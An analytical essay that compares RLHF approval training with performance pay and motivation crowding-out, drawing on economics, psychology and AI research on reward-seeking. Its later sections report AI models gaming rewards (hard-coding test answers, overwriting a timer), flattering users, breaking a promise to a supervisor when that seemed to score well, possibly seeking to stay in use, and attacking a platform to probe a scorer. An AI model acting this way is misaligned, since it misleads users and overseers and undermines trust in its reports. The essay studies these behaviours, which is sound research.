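Contracts between people are incomplete too, but they work fairly well because employees fill the gaps with common sense, custom and law. The 2018 paper proposes research into AI systems that could fill gaps the same way. To the extent that a model already does this, perhaps after imitating many decent answers, its behaviour will reflect more than its reward. That would make it harder to infer the trainers' wishes from the model's behaviour, since some of its good conduct would be conduct they hadn't rewarded.

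Reading wishes from the reward is no easier, even when the reward is public. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out the best rate of pay for the measured task when nobody can measure the other one. If the measurement is exact, their formula becomes

best w = B_p − B_a × (C_pa / C_aa)

B_p is what an extra unit of pleasing is worth to the principal, and B_a is what an extra unit of accuracy is worth. The fraction is the rate at which accuracy becomes more tiring as the agent works more on pleasing, divided by the rate at which it becomes more tiring as he works more on accuracy. In the first version of the worker example, where pleasing and accuracy compete, the fraction is 0.5.

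Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one client values pleasing at 1 and accuracy at 0, a second values them at 1.5 and 1, and a third values both at 2. The formula gives all three the same best reward, 1, and the worker responds to each with the same mixture of pleasing and accuracy. Someone who saw only the reward could not tell the client who is indifferent to accuracy from the one who values it as much as being pleased. If the third client ignored side effects and set the reward at 2, the full value she places on pleasing, she would get no accuracy at all and would look to an outsider like someone who despised it.

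Holmstrom and Milgrom advise weakening the reward on what can be measured when something important can't be measured. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is giving the reward less weight in the RLHF objective, which keeps the model closer to its base policy. But the advice works for builders because they take some care without a bonus. A developer who weakens the reward gets whatever the base policy already does, so the remedy depends on the base model already behaving decently. Supporters of the corruption account also need to assume this.

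They also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. A developer can do something similar within a single model by scoring mathematics and code with automatic checks and using people's judgements only where nothing better exists. Training would still rely on human approval for personal advice and feedback on people's writing, where flattery may be hardest to detect.

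A better measure of accuracy would make it easier to tell whether a developer trained on approval because it wanted a popular model or because it couldn't measure accuracy well. Suppose a developer finds a cheap and reliable way to score accuracy, but using it makes the model less popular. If the developer adopts it anyway, measurement was the problem; if not, the developer presumably wanted popularity more. InstructGPT is a mixed case, because its researchers had a way to assess truthfulness and still gave it second priority in training.

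Competition can lead a firm to offer rewards that reflect neither what it wants nor what it can measure. In *Bonus Culture* (2016), Bénabou and Tirole model firms that compete for talented staff. The competition raises performance pay and shifts effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. A firm might prefer smaller bonuses but still pay large ones because its rivals do. AI companies that compete for users could be in a similar position.

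### Explaining a fault after the event

Because reward can come from so many sources, the exposure account can seem impossible to disprove. If a model flatters people, its raters must like praise; if it is blunt, they must like candour; if it is long-winded, they must mistake length for effort; and if it refuses harmless requests, the company must fear a scandal. Any of these explanations may be true, but it is circular to infer the reward from the fault and then use the reward to explain the fault.

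To avoid this, a supporter has to measure the reward separately from the behaviour. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of sales staff is a useful precedent. It implies that firms should employ salespeople directly, on weaker incentives, when individual sales are hard to measure. They cite Anderson and Schmittlein, who found that among electronics companies this difficulty was the best predictor of whether a company used its own sales force or independent agents. The finding is older than the theory, so the theory didn't forecast it. But Anderson and Schmittlein assessed how hard sales were to measure separately from who did the selling, so the two could have turned out to be unrelated.

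Language models should make such tests easier. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI, partly because the performance measure is unusually transparent. A manager's opinion of her staff is mostly in her head, but a researcher can use a reward model to score any answer. Before training begins, he can measure the reward gap for each sort of question and commit to a forecast, which has to include questions on which flattery should fall. Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of change in roughly this way, and it matched their expectation.

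Supporters of this view also make a prediction that they have not tested. If raters favour agreement partly because they share the user's misconceptions, the bias should be strongest when users judge the replies to their own prompts, and weaker when other people judge them. A developer could test this by training two models on the same prompts, one with each kind of rater. If the models turned out equally sycophantic, shared misconceptions could not be an important cause. A supporter might then say that raters simply find agreement kinder, but would have to predict, before the next experiment, what would reduce that preference.

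Outsiders can rarely do any of this for commercial models, because companies don't publish their reward models or say how they weigh different signals. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that companies keep changing their models without explaining what they changed, so a researcher may not be testing the same system from one month to the next. Claims that a particular chatbot's flattery exposes its maker's incentives mostly rest on the maker's own statements, or on circular reasoning that infers the reward from the fault.

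Finally, a supporter has to name some faults that should not appear. Suppose a developer rewards a model only for praising poems, checks that the reward model gives no credit for dishonesty about anything else, and then finds the model falsifying its software test results. The supporter should count this against her account. She could attribute it to raters rewarding "pleasing appearances" only if she had already defined that category to include software tests.

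## What performance pay has done to public servants

The example of public servants supports the corruption account only if performance pay weakens people's motives, and doesn't just change who takes the job or which tasks they attend to. The most telling evidence is how people behave once the performance pay ends.

### Puzzles, praise and toys

Deci reported his first experiments in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). The puzzle experiment had only 24 participants, all students, who came for three sessions and fitted blocks together to match pictures. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico describe the procedure in *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019). In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and an observer secretly timed how long each student kept working on the puzzles when they could read magazines instead. In the second session,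 one group earned $1 for every puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told them the money had run out.

Behaviourist theories of the time implied that effort would rise with payment and then return to its old level. Deci expected it to end up lower. The students who had earned money reduced the free time they spent on the puzzles by more than the unpaid group did, but the difference was only marginally significant.

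Deci's second experiment took place at a student newspaper, where two teams of four wrote headlines. One team received 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, that team hardly improved, while the unpaid team kept getting faster. Speed is a doubtful measure of enjoyment, though, and with only two teams, almost any other difference between them could explain the result. In a third experiment, Deci praised students instead of paying them, and they kept up their interest in the puzzles while the control group's declined. Even Richard Ryan, Deci's long-time collaborator, and his co-authors concede that the 1971 paper would very likely not be published today.

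Later experiments gave similar results. Warneken and Tomasello, whose work Ryan and colleagues also describe, studied toddlers of about 20 months, who tried to help an adult with a dropped or out-of-reach object nearly 90% of the time. Some toddlers then got a toy for helping, some got thanks and some got no response. On a return visit, those who had received toys helped less than the other two groups. A toddler's wish to help is closer to a public servant's wish to serve than interest in a puzzle is. The toys seem to have weakened that wish, although the children who had received them may have been holding out for another.

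Psychologists have argued for decades about what such experiments show. Cameron and Pierce pooled them in 1994 and concluded that the harm was minimal and largely irrelevant to education policy, according to *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001). Two years later Eisenberger and Cameron called the harm a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan then pooled 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (1999) and found that rewards reduced the time people freely spent on an activity. The reduction was 0.40 standard deviations when the reward was for engaging in the activity, 0.36 for completing it and 0.28 for doing it well. If free time follows a bell curve, a reduction of 0.40 means that about 66% of unrewarded people spend longer on the activity than the average rewarded person. Positive feedback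 increased the time by 0.33 standard deviations.

People's reported interest fell much less, by 0.15 for engagement rewards and 0.17 for completion rewards. The case that their motives changed therefore depends mainly on what they did, and people can stop doing something for reasons other than losing interest.

Deci and his co-authors blamed the earlier conclusion on wrong numbers and misclassified studies. Ryan and colleagues say that all but one of the meta-analyses support their side. In *Financial Incentives and Performance* (2022), Cala, Havranek and colleagues, economists from outside the dispute, call the same results "not clear-cut" and note that none of the psychologists' meta-analyses corrected for publication bias. Shaw and Gupta (2015), in *Let the evidence speak again!*, still describe the erosion of motivation as a myth. Material rewards that people expect probably do reduce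 how much of their free time they later spend on a task, but the effect may be smaller than the 1999 figures. Most of the evidence comes from short, pleasant tasks that people don't do for a living.

### The day-care fine

The most famous result from outside the laboratory comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for parents who came at least ten minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of the seventeenth week, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the paper's figures.

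| | Weeks 1–4: no fine | Weeks 5–16: fine at six centres | Weeks 17–20: fine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled parents' lateness, which stayed high after the centres withdrew it. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues summarise a popular explanation that the fine worked as a price and turned the teachers' extra time into something parents could buy. On that reading, parents had been punctual partly out of consideration for the teachers, and the fine weakened that consideration.

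Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which parents don't become less considerate. The parents' contract gave closing time as four o'clock but didn't specify the consequence of coming later. A parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as the centre refusing to keep the child. Parents learned from the fine that the worst they faced was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after it was cancelled. This would explain why lateness rose gradually over the first few weeks, as parents tested how the centres would react, and why it didn't fall afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that the change in behaviour outlasted the penalty by at least four weeks, but not whether the parents' motives changed.

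A French city later fined parents for lateness and got a different result after a year. It had consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Any of these differences could matter, but the threat of exclusion fits the second explanation particularly well, because those parents knew they risked something worse than a fine.

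### Who takes a public job

In a meta-analysis by Weibel, Rost and Osterloh (2010), financial incentives reduced performance on interesting tasks. If that is right, it is fairly good evidence of a weakened motive. People did worse at the task they were paid for, so the decline can't be explained by their shifting effort towards paid work. Differences in who took part can't explain it either in experiments that assigned payment at random. But little of the evidence came from public servants. George and van der Wal (2023) note in *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* that it came mostly from management and economics journals and from the private sector.

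Georgellis, Iossa and Tabvuma, in *Crowding Out Intrinsic Motivation in the Public Sector*, studied who takes public sector jobs, not how public servants work under a bonus. In a survey that followed about 10,000 British people from 1991 to 2004, they found 747 cases of a full-time employee voluntarily leaving a private employer for a public one. They used the records of similar people already in the public sector to estimate how much each private sector employee would earn there and how satisfied he or she would be with the work itself.

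Employees were more likely to move if they could expect more satisfying work, and less likely if they could expect better pay. The coefficient on satisfaction was 0.58 for men and 0.89 for women, and the coefficient on pay was −2.15 for men and −1.27 for women. (These numbers give the direction of each effect but don't translate directly into percentages.) When the researchers divided up the public sector, pay had a clear negative effect only in the National Health Service and higher education, which they combined, with a coefficient of −2.80. The coefficient was −1.03 in central government, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and 0.08 in local government. Pay also had a clear negative effect among the lowest-paid quarter of employees, but not among the highest-paid.

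Georgellis and colleagues conclude that better pay deters people who care about the work. Their model doesn't test this directly, because it has separate terms for expected pay and expected satisfaction but none for whether pay deters devoted people more than others. As they acknowledge, satisfaction with the work is a loose measure of public spirit. A university physicist, for example, may love laboratory work without wanting to serve the public. They also study the general level of earnings, not pay linked to performance.

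Even if their interpretation is correct, the study shows a changed mix of people and leaves open whether anyone's motives weakened.

Mellström and Johannesson ran an experiment to test Titmuss's claim that payment discourages blood donation. Women gave less blood when offered money, while men gave about the same. When donors could pass the money to charity, women's donations recovered. The women evidently still wanted to help, but accepting cash seems to have spoiled the gesture.

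### Bonuses in health care

*Performance-Related Pay and the Crowding Out of Motivation in the Public Sector* (Bellé, 2015) reports a randomised experiment with nurses at a local health authority in Italy. Performance-related pay improved the nurses' work even when others knew about the rewards, but by less than when the rewards stayed secret. The gap was wider among nurses who had met someone who benefited from their efforts, and a symbolic reward in place of money caused no crowding out. A nurse's private wish to help patients shouldn't depend on who knows about her bonus, so the money probably affected how she looked to other people.

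*Physician Performance Pay* reports a more worrying mix of results from an experiment with German primary-care doctors. Doctors who normally received a fixed sum per patient could also earn a bonus for meeting a quality threshold. On average, the bonus improved the care they chose and made them less likely to undertreat patients, but it also crowded out behaviour that put the patient's interests first. The doctors may have come to care less about patients, or, just as plausibly, they may have aimed at the threshold because it paid. In the second case the bonus redirected their effort, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies. In either case, anyone who looked only at the average improvement would miss the loss.

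The same difficulty affects studies of ordinary workplaces, where large bonuses usually raise output. *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding Out of Nonmonetary Motives* deals with it by comparing the same paid workers under different conditions, so a change in who was working can't explain the result. In the experiment, strong incentives displaced other reasons for working hard, although a minority of workers reported feeling more motivated. Of the workplace studies, this one comes closest to showing that workers' motives changed.

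In Nigeria, by contrast, incentives seem to have improved even the work that they didn't cover. Bauhoff and Kandpal (2024), in *Information, Loss Framing, and Spillovers in Pay-for-Performance*, gave 1,359 health workers in 690 clinics a checklist of important clinical actions, then randomly assigned them rewards, penalties or no incentive for treating hypothetical patients. Rewards and penalties both improved performance by 20%. Workers also did better on actions that earned nothing, which suggests that they didn't just shift effort to the rewarded ones. Perhaps taking more care over one part of an examination makes it easier to take care over the rest. But being thorough with an imaginary patient takes little effort, and the study measured behaviour while the incentives applied.

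*What Happens When Donors Pull Out?* draws on interviews in the Democratic Republic of Congo with health workers who had recently lost donor-funded performance pay and others who had never had it. The two groups gave similar reasons for doing the job, but those who had lost the payments admitted to working less hard, arriving late and missing days. One said that some health centres now did only 10% of their work. These workers may have lost motivation, but they may instead have returned to their earlier level of effort when the bonus ended, or resented the cut in income. To show that the payments had crowded out motivation, researchers would need to find that these workers' effort had fallen below its level before the payments, or below that of similar workers who never received any.

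*Reviewing the evidence on health financing for effective coverage* calls the evidence on this question from low- and middle-income countries "at best inconclusive". It adds that the research behind the worry comes from rich countries and concerns charitable acts that people usually do unpaid, such as giving blood. Health workers are already paid, so a bonus is a much smaller change for them.

### What the averages hide

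George and van der Wal combined 48 results from 13 studies of public organisations, 11 of them observational and two experimental. On average, performance pay had a small positive association (a correlation below 0.20) with employees' attitudes and performance. The association was weaker for performance than for attitudes such as job satisfaction, and stronger in Asia than in Europe or the United States. It almost disappeared in studies that ran experiments or drew their data from more than one source. Much of the association may therefore come from surveys in which the same employees described both their pay and their work, since contented employees are likely to speak well of both.

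This average is weak evidence against crowding out, though it is sometimes cited as such. George and van der Wal left out studies of public service motivation, the desire to serve the public, because researchers usually treat it as a cause of good work rather than a result. Their average could look the same even if performance pay had weakened that desire and strengthened the appeal of money by about as much.

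Cala and colleagues assembled a larger body of evidence, 1,568 estimates from 44 economics experiments. To compare effects on school grades, blood donations and office work, they converted each estimate into a partial correlation:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, and df is the degrees of freedom, which increase with the number of observations. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when t is about 2 or more. At t = 2, r is 0.30 with 40 degrees of freedom but only 0.03 with 4,000. A small experiment's result is therefore significant only if the estimated effect is large, and if significant results are easier to publish, the effects reported in published small experiments will tend to be too large.

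One way to correct for this is to fit a line through all the estimates:

r = r₀ + γ × (standard error of r)

A positive γ suggests that imprecise studies report inflated effects, and r₀ is the effect expected from a study with no error. The average correlation was already tiny before any correction, at 0.046. Five versions of this method gave corrected figures between 0.014 and 0.035, and most of the other methods that Cala and colleagues tried gave about 0.02. One of these other methods indicated that significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. After the researchers also allowed for differences in design, only laboratory experiments still showed an effect distinguishable from zero, with a correlation of 0.07.

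An average near zero could mean that money motivates people and crowds out their other motives to about the same extent. In that case, money should work better on dull tasks, where people have little enthusiasm to lose. But the uncorrected averages were 0.069 for appealing tasks and 0.025 for unappealing ones, the reverse of what Weibel and her colleagues' findings would suggest. Cala and colleagues caution that people disagree about which tasks are appealing, and that thinking about a reward may distract people from any kind of work. Their results count against the idea that bonuses reliably improve performance, but they don't show that bonuses generally damage motives.

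### When crowding out appears

This record supports Frey's cautious claim that pay backfires under identifiable conditions better than it supports a general law that pay backfires. Material rewards are most likely to crowd out motivation when people already do something willingly, expect the reward, and have to do the thing to get it. Deci found no such effect in 1972 when he paid people just for turning up. Praise usually does no harm and often helps, which weakens the analogy between payment and approval. But Ryan, Mims and Koestner found in 1983 that praise raised motivation only when it told people how well they had done, and that the benefit disappeared when it came across as an attempt to control them.

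Crowding out is also more likely when other people can see the payment and the act would otherwise make the person doing it look good. The cases of the Italian nurses and the blood donors offered cash both suggest this, and it isn't clear in either case that people cared less about those they were helping.

The size of the payment also matters. In another experiment, people who received a small amount for each unit of work did worse than people who received nothing, but a large enough amount improved performance. A small payment or fine can replace a vague obligation with a low, definite price, as may have happened in Haifa. Large payments can also weaken other motives, even while they raise output.

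The evidence that performance pay changes public servants' motives is thin. The British findings concern who moves into public jobs, the Italian ones may concern reputation, and the German doctors may have been aiming at a target. A supporter of the corruption account can fairly say that rewards sometimes weaken existing motives, but not that they normally do. To apply the idea to a new case, she has to show that a willing disposition existed before the reward, that the reward was of the kind that displaces one, and that the disposition was still weaker after the reward ended.

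## Whether reward is a payment to the model

Deci's students knew that each puzzle earned them a dollar, and the experimenter told them when the money ran out. The parents in Haifa read a notice about the fine. Most versions of crowding out depend on such knowledge, because a payment can hardly change what a task means to someone who never learns of it. In ordinary RLHF, nobody tells the model its reward, which is a number that the training software uses to adjust the model.

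### One training step

The model samples an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. The software then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each answer is, by a rule called the policy gradient:

new θ = θ + α × (r − b) × ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the prompt and y for the sampled answer. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The score is r, the baseline b is roughly the score to expect on that prompt, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes an answer more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below. Real systems follow the same principle, but they average over many answers and limit how far one step can go.

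Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can only flatter or be candid, and that it flatters 20% of the time. Its single weight is the log-odds of flattering. Flattery scores 1, candour scores 0, the baseline is the average score of 0.2, and α is 1. If the model flatters, the step raises its chance of flattering to 32%. If it is candid, the chance still rises, but only to 20.6%. If the model flattered only once in a thousand answers, its weight would move about 1/160 as far per step on average, because reward strengthens behaviour the model already produces at least occasionally, and this model would rarely flatter.

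The score r never appears in the model's input. It affects the model only by changing its weights, which normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so a user's thumbs-up has no effect on the conversation. If a user types "thanks, that's perfect", the model does receive that message, but as part of the prompt, like a promised tip.

### After the reward ends

A model that flatters in training will also flatter in use, because nobody has changed its weights since. This would happen whether approval training had ruined an honest model or the model had simply learned what its raters liked. Good habits persist in the same way. So although continued flattery would be revealing in a public servant, in a deployed model it is not evidence for either the corruption account or the exposure account over the other.

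Continuing the training without the reward doesn't recreate Deci's experiment either. If every answer gets the same score, r − b is zero and the rule doesn't change the weights. If the developer keeps the KL penalty, it pulls the model back towards the base policy. A perfect optimiser would return there however long the earlier rewards had lasted, so the recovery would show only that the penalty works.

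### Biscuits and breeding

Some alignment researchers conclude that reinforcement learning works by selection and not by incentive, so that training a model is more like breeding dogs than rewarding them. An owner who gives a dog a biscuit for sitting relies on the dog liking biscuits. A breeder could instead tell a hundred dogs to sit, breed only from those that did, and repeat this for many generations. The resulting dogs would sit on command even if none of them had ever eaten a biscuit.

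A common explanation of dishonesty in models is that they deceive raters "to get reward". This could mean that raters mistakenly approve of some deceptive answers and training makes such answers more common, which requires no motive in the model. It could also mean that training has produced a model that aims at approval and deceives people to win it. The raters' mistakes are evidence for the first claim but don't establish the second.

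In a video-game experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. The reward had favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally all along, so it would be misleading to say that the agent wanted the coin in training and something else afterwards. Neither account of sycophancy fits this case well. The trainers rewarded exactly what they wanted, so the fault doesn't expose a bad incentive, and the agent had no earlier goal of reaching coins that training could have corrupted.

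The breeding comparison has flaws too. Training adjusts one network in small steps, so it can only reach models close to the current one, even if a more distant model would score higher. Biscuits, meanwhile, aren't purely an incentive. A well-trained dog still sits after its owner stops carrying them, because the rewards have also changed its habits. Rewards change people's habits too, and their brains change with experience much as a network's weights do. But people also remember earlier payments and anticipate the next, and an employer who offers a bonus relies on that.

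De Font Reaulx points out in a set of slides from 2026 that in theories of human and animal behaviour, reward is supposed to be both a signal that updates the agent and is simple enough to be innate, and something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. In RLHF the score updates the model, but whether the model also tries to achieve it is a separate question.

### The case against reward as a goal

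The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained with reward usually won't come to pursue reward itself. He thinks of reward as a tool that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", strengthening whatever processes led to the rewarded action. In his view, many people expect a clever agent to pursue reward because they treat it as a statement of how good an outcome is.

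Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. The robot might later work out that the button changes how it behaves. But nothing in its training has made it seek button presses, and it may have a reason not to press the button itself. Doing so would strengthen its tendency to press the button, and it would then put away less rubbish.

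Turner argues that agents don't necessarily want reward just because training selects them for getting it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim in life. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If being selected for something were enough to make an agent want it, a robot that always worked in a blue room would want blue walls.

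Turner later conceded that, for language models, he had been wrong to assume that an agent early in training would know nothing about reward, and so would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model learns about reinforcement learning from text before its own reinforcement learning begins. It may also learn the stereotype that clever AI systems chase reward. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

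In December 2025 he returned to the subject because language models were often cheating on coding tasks, and people had asked him whether this refuted the essay. He answered that "reward hacking" can mean two things. A model may find an unintended way to pass a test, for example by writing the expected answers directly into its code, or it may try to increase the reward for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the function that calculates it. Nearly all the cheating that researchers had seen was of the first kind. He pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned easier forms of cheating still very rarely altered its own reward function.

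Some cases are hard to classify. One commenter mentioned a model that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer to read zero. The timer could be part of the reward or just a faulty instrument that the reward relied on. But Turner's distinction helps the exposure account with ordinary cases. A model that writes test answers into its code may have learned a habit that scored well, without having any interest in the score.

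### How a model could come to pursue its score

Critics reply that some systems plainly do optimise reward. The Go program AlphaGo chose moves partly by estimating how likely each was to win. A developer can also have a language model write many answers and show the user only the one the reward model scores highest, so that the search for a high score takes place while the system is in use.

The policy gradient can also produce a reward-seeker. A simple network trained to choose between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward, learns to pull the left lever. If the rewards are reversed after training, it keeps pulling the left lever indefinitely. A second network has a memory, receives the reward as an input after each pull, and trains in a world where the levers sometimes swap. After several failures, it will switch levers without any change to its weights. The same training rule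 can therefore produce either a habit or a way of pursuing reward. A chatbot in ordinary RLHF is more like the first network because it doesn't receive its rewards as input, but it may be able to predict them from what it has read about raters' preferences.

*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a reward-seeking model is plausible because the single aim of scoring well helps in every training task. A habit of hard-coding answers helps only when there are tests to cheat, so training strengthens it less often. The essay counts a model as reward-seeking even if it cares only about the score a reward model would give, or about doing well by the training criteria. It doesn't claim that such models are certain to arise.

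The essay also describes models that look alike in training but want different things. One might want a high reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a score. Another might care only about the return on its current action:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Developers usually give a language model one score at the end of an episode. If they also set γ to 1, every action has the same return, equal to that score, so a model that cares about the return on each action behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. A third kind of model might want to remain in use, and would give up reward if a high score was likely to get it replaced. Its nearest human counterpart is an employee who fears dismissal, whose behavior would be hard to predict from the bonus she is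 offered.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Arguments about what training might produce can't settle whether a model has learned a habit or learned to pursue reward. Both lead to the same answers as long as the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning.

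The researchers first wrote thousands of documents, such as company memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the copies' behavior then differs in line with what each was told the grader prefers, the model is sensitive to what it thinks will score well. The documents give the two authorities opposite preferences because a model told only that the grader likes a certain style may assume that users like it too.

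Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew between the early and late versions of o3. The growth was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets. The results changed much less when the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against each other. Most of the tests concerned harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

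In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column, calculated from the rounded percentages, compares the two rates in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the scale the researchers use for coding style.

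| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version behaved much more like someone who has just read the terms of a bonus. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version did, so training hadn't simply made it more dishonest. Its honesty had come to depend more on whether it expected honesty to score well, as the stronger form of the corruption account predicts.

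But there is no sign that the training displaced an honest disposition. Before it saw any of the documents, the early version broke its promise much more often than either of the trained copies in the table. Both sets of documents discussed honesty at length, which probably made both copies more careful. The grader was also an automatic checker of code, so the result may not carry over to people's approval. The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and the weakest result was for the model trained to please users. On three of the four sets of tasks, that model seemed to favour the grader slightly over users.

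A further result complicates Turner's distinction. The researchers applied their method to a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had learned to cheat on tests. On one question of coding style, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, learning to cheat raised the shift from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat on tests therefore seems to make a model more responsive to its grader in general. Turner would still require an attempt to seize the reward signal before he called a model a reward optimiser, and greater responsiveness isn't such an attempt.

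Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face seemed "primarily motivated by" understanding how a scorer worked. However, the scorer was automatic and did not involve human approval.

### Staff, applicants and children

A bonus influences existing staff because they expect it. The comparison applies to a model only to the extent that the model has beliefs about its grader and acts on them, as the late version of o3 did. Of the four mechanisms behind crowding out, the message a reward carries is most likely to apply to such a model, since it could treat what it knows about its rewards as evidence of what its trainers want. Self-image is a weaker candidate. The model can't remember being rewarded, though it might have read that models like it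 are helpful because raters reward helpfulness, and drawn conclusions about its own motives. Loss of autonomy still has no obvious counterpart. Holmstrom and Milgrom's diversion of effort fits well, but in their theory the worker keeps all his original motives.

The policy gradient works more like hiring than payment, but only one of the four mechanisms, the change in who takes part, carries over to this comparison. Hiring one applicant also doesn't change the others, whereas a model's answers all come from the same weights. Rewarding flattery about poems could therefore change what the model says about medicine.

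Parents reward particular acts in the hope of forming a child's character, and it's unsurprising when the habits outlast the rewards. Bénabou and Tirole also thought upbringing suited their argument about the message in a reward, although a model in ordinary RLHF gets no such message unless it infers it some other way. The remaining danger is that the reward strengthens a tendency to please instead of a tendency to be truthful.

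Upbringing is therefore the best of these comparisons for ordinary RLHF, though performance pay becomes more apt as models learn to reason about their graders. A supporter of the corruption account can accept this, but most of the experiments on crowding out then give her little support, because they involved people who knew they were being paid, and her claim is about a learner that doesn't know it is being rewarded. She has to argue instead that training on approval teaches models the wrong things, and support this with evidence from models.

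### What would show a model treating reward as pay

A paid worker changes what she does when she hears that the terms have changed. To test whether a chatbot treats human approval as pay, researchers could train copies of it on different sets of documents about its raters. In one set, the raters reward correcting a user's mistakes although users prefer agreement, and in the other, they reward agreement although users want correction. If the model corrects people out of habit, it should do so equally often in both cases, but if it treats approval as pay, it should do whatever the raters reward.

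Telling a model that nobody will score its answer is a less informative test. A worker who works only for the bonus may slack off without one, and a reward-seeking model might too. But as Redwood Research notes, a model could learn to always act as though it were in training, because slacking in training would have reduced its reward. A model that keeps working hard may therefore still be a reward-seeker.

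Redwood Research also proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. This is closer to Turner's criterion. He would accept that a model optimises reward if, after ordinary training, it tried to influence the reward signal itself and chose a higher reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied situations. But the model may not believe the offer, and a model that wants to remain in use would have good reason to refuse it.

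A model's written reasoning can help show whether it acts for reward, but only if researchers distinguish mentioning a grader from acting because of one. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) makes this distinction for requests in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. A second model reads the reasoning and separately records whether the first mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader or the scoring as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. Even a stated reason is uncertain evidence because, as Turner points out, "to get a higher reward" may be loose language for doing the task well, or a phrase the model picked up from writing about AI.

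These tests could show crowding out only if researchers also ran them before the approval training. Suppose a model corrects users equally often whatever it believes about its raters. The developer then rewards it for correcting users, and afterwards it does so only when it believes raters will approve. The reward would have replaced a disposition that didn't depend on approval with one that did, even though the raters had rewarded the right answers throughout. If the model still corrected users whatever it believed about the raters, the training would have taught it the right disposition, or at least done it no harm.

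## Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers can also compare a model before and after approval training to see whether the training creates sycophancy, amplifies it or makes no difference. The plain corruption account holds only if the training created most of it.

Researchers have made this comparison repeatedly since 2022, and their results seem to contradict each other, partly because they measured different things and studied models trained on different text. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy and notes that current research doesn't check how people perceive the answers.

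### Flattery before RLHF

An early Anthropic study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), tested whether models adopt a user's opinions. In a typical prompt, a user introduces herself as Alice, a language researcher who finds recent work in her field remarkable, then asks the model to agree or disagree that most research on one topic is on the wrong track. Across many such prompts, a model that ignored the introductions would match the user's view about half the time.

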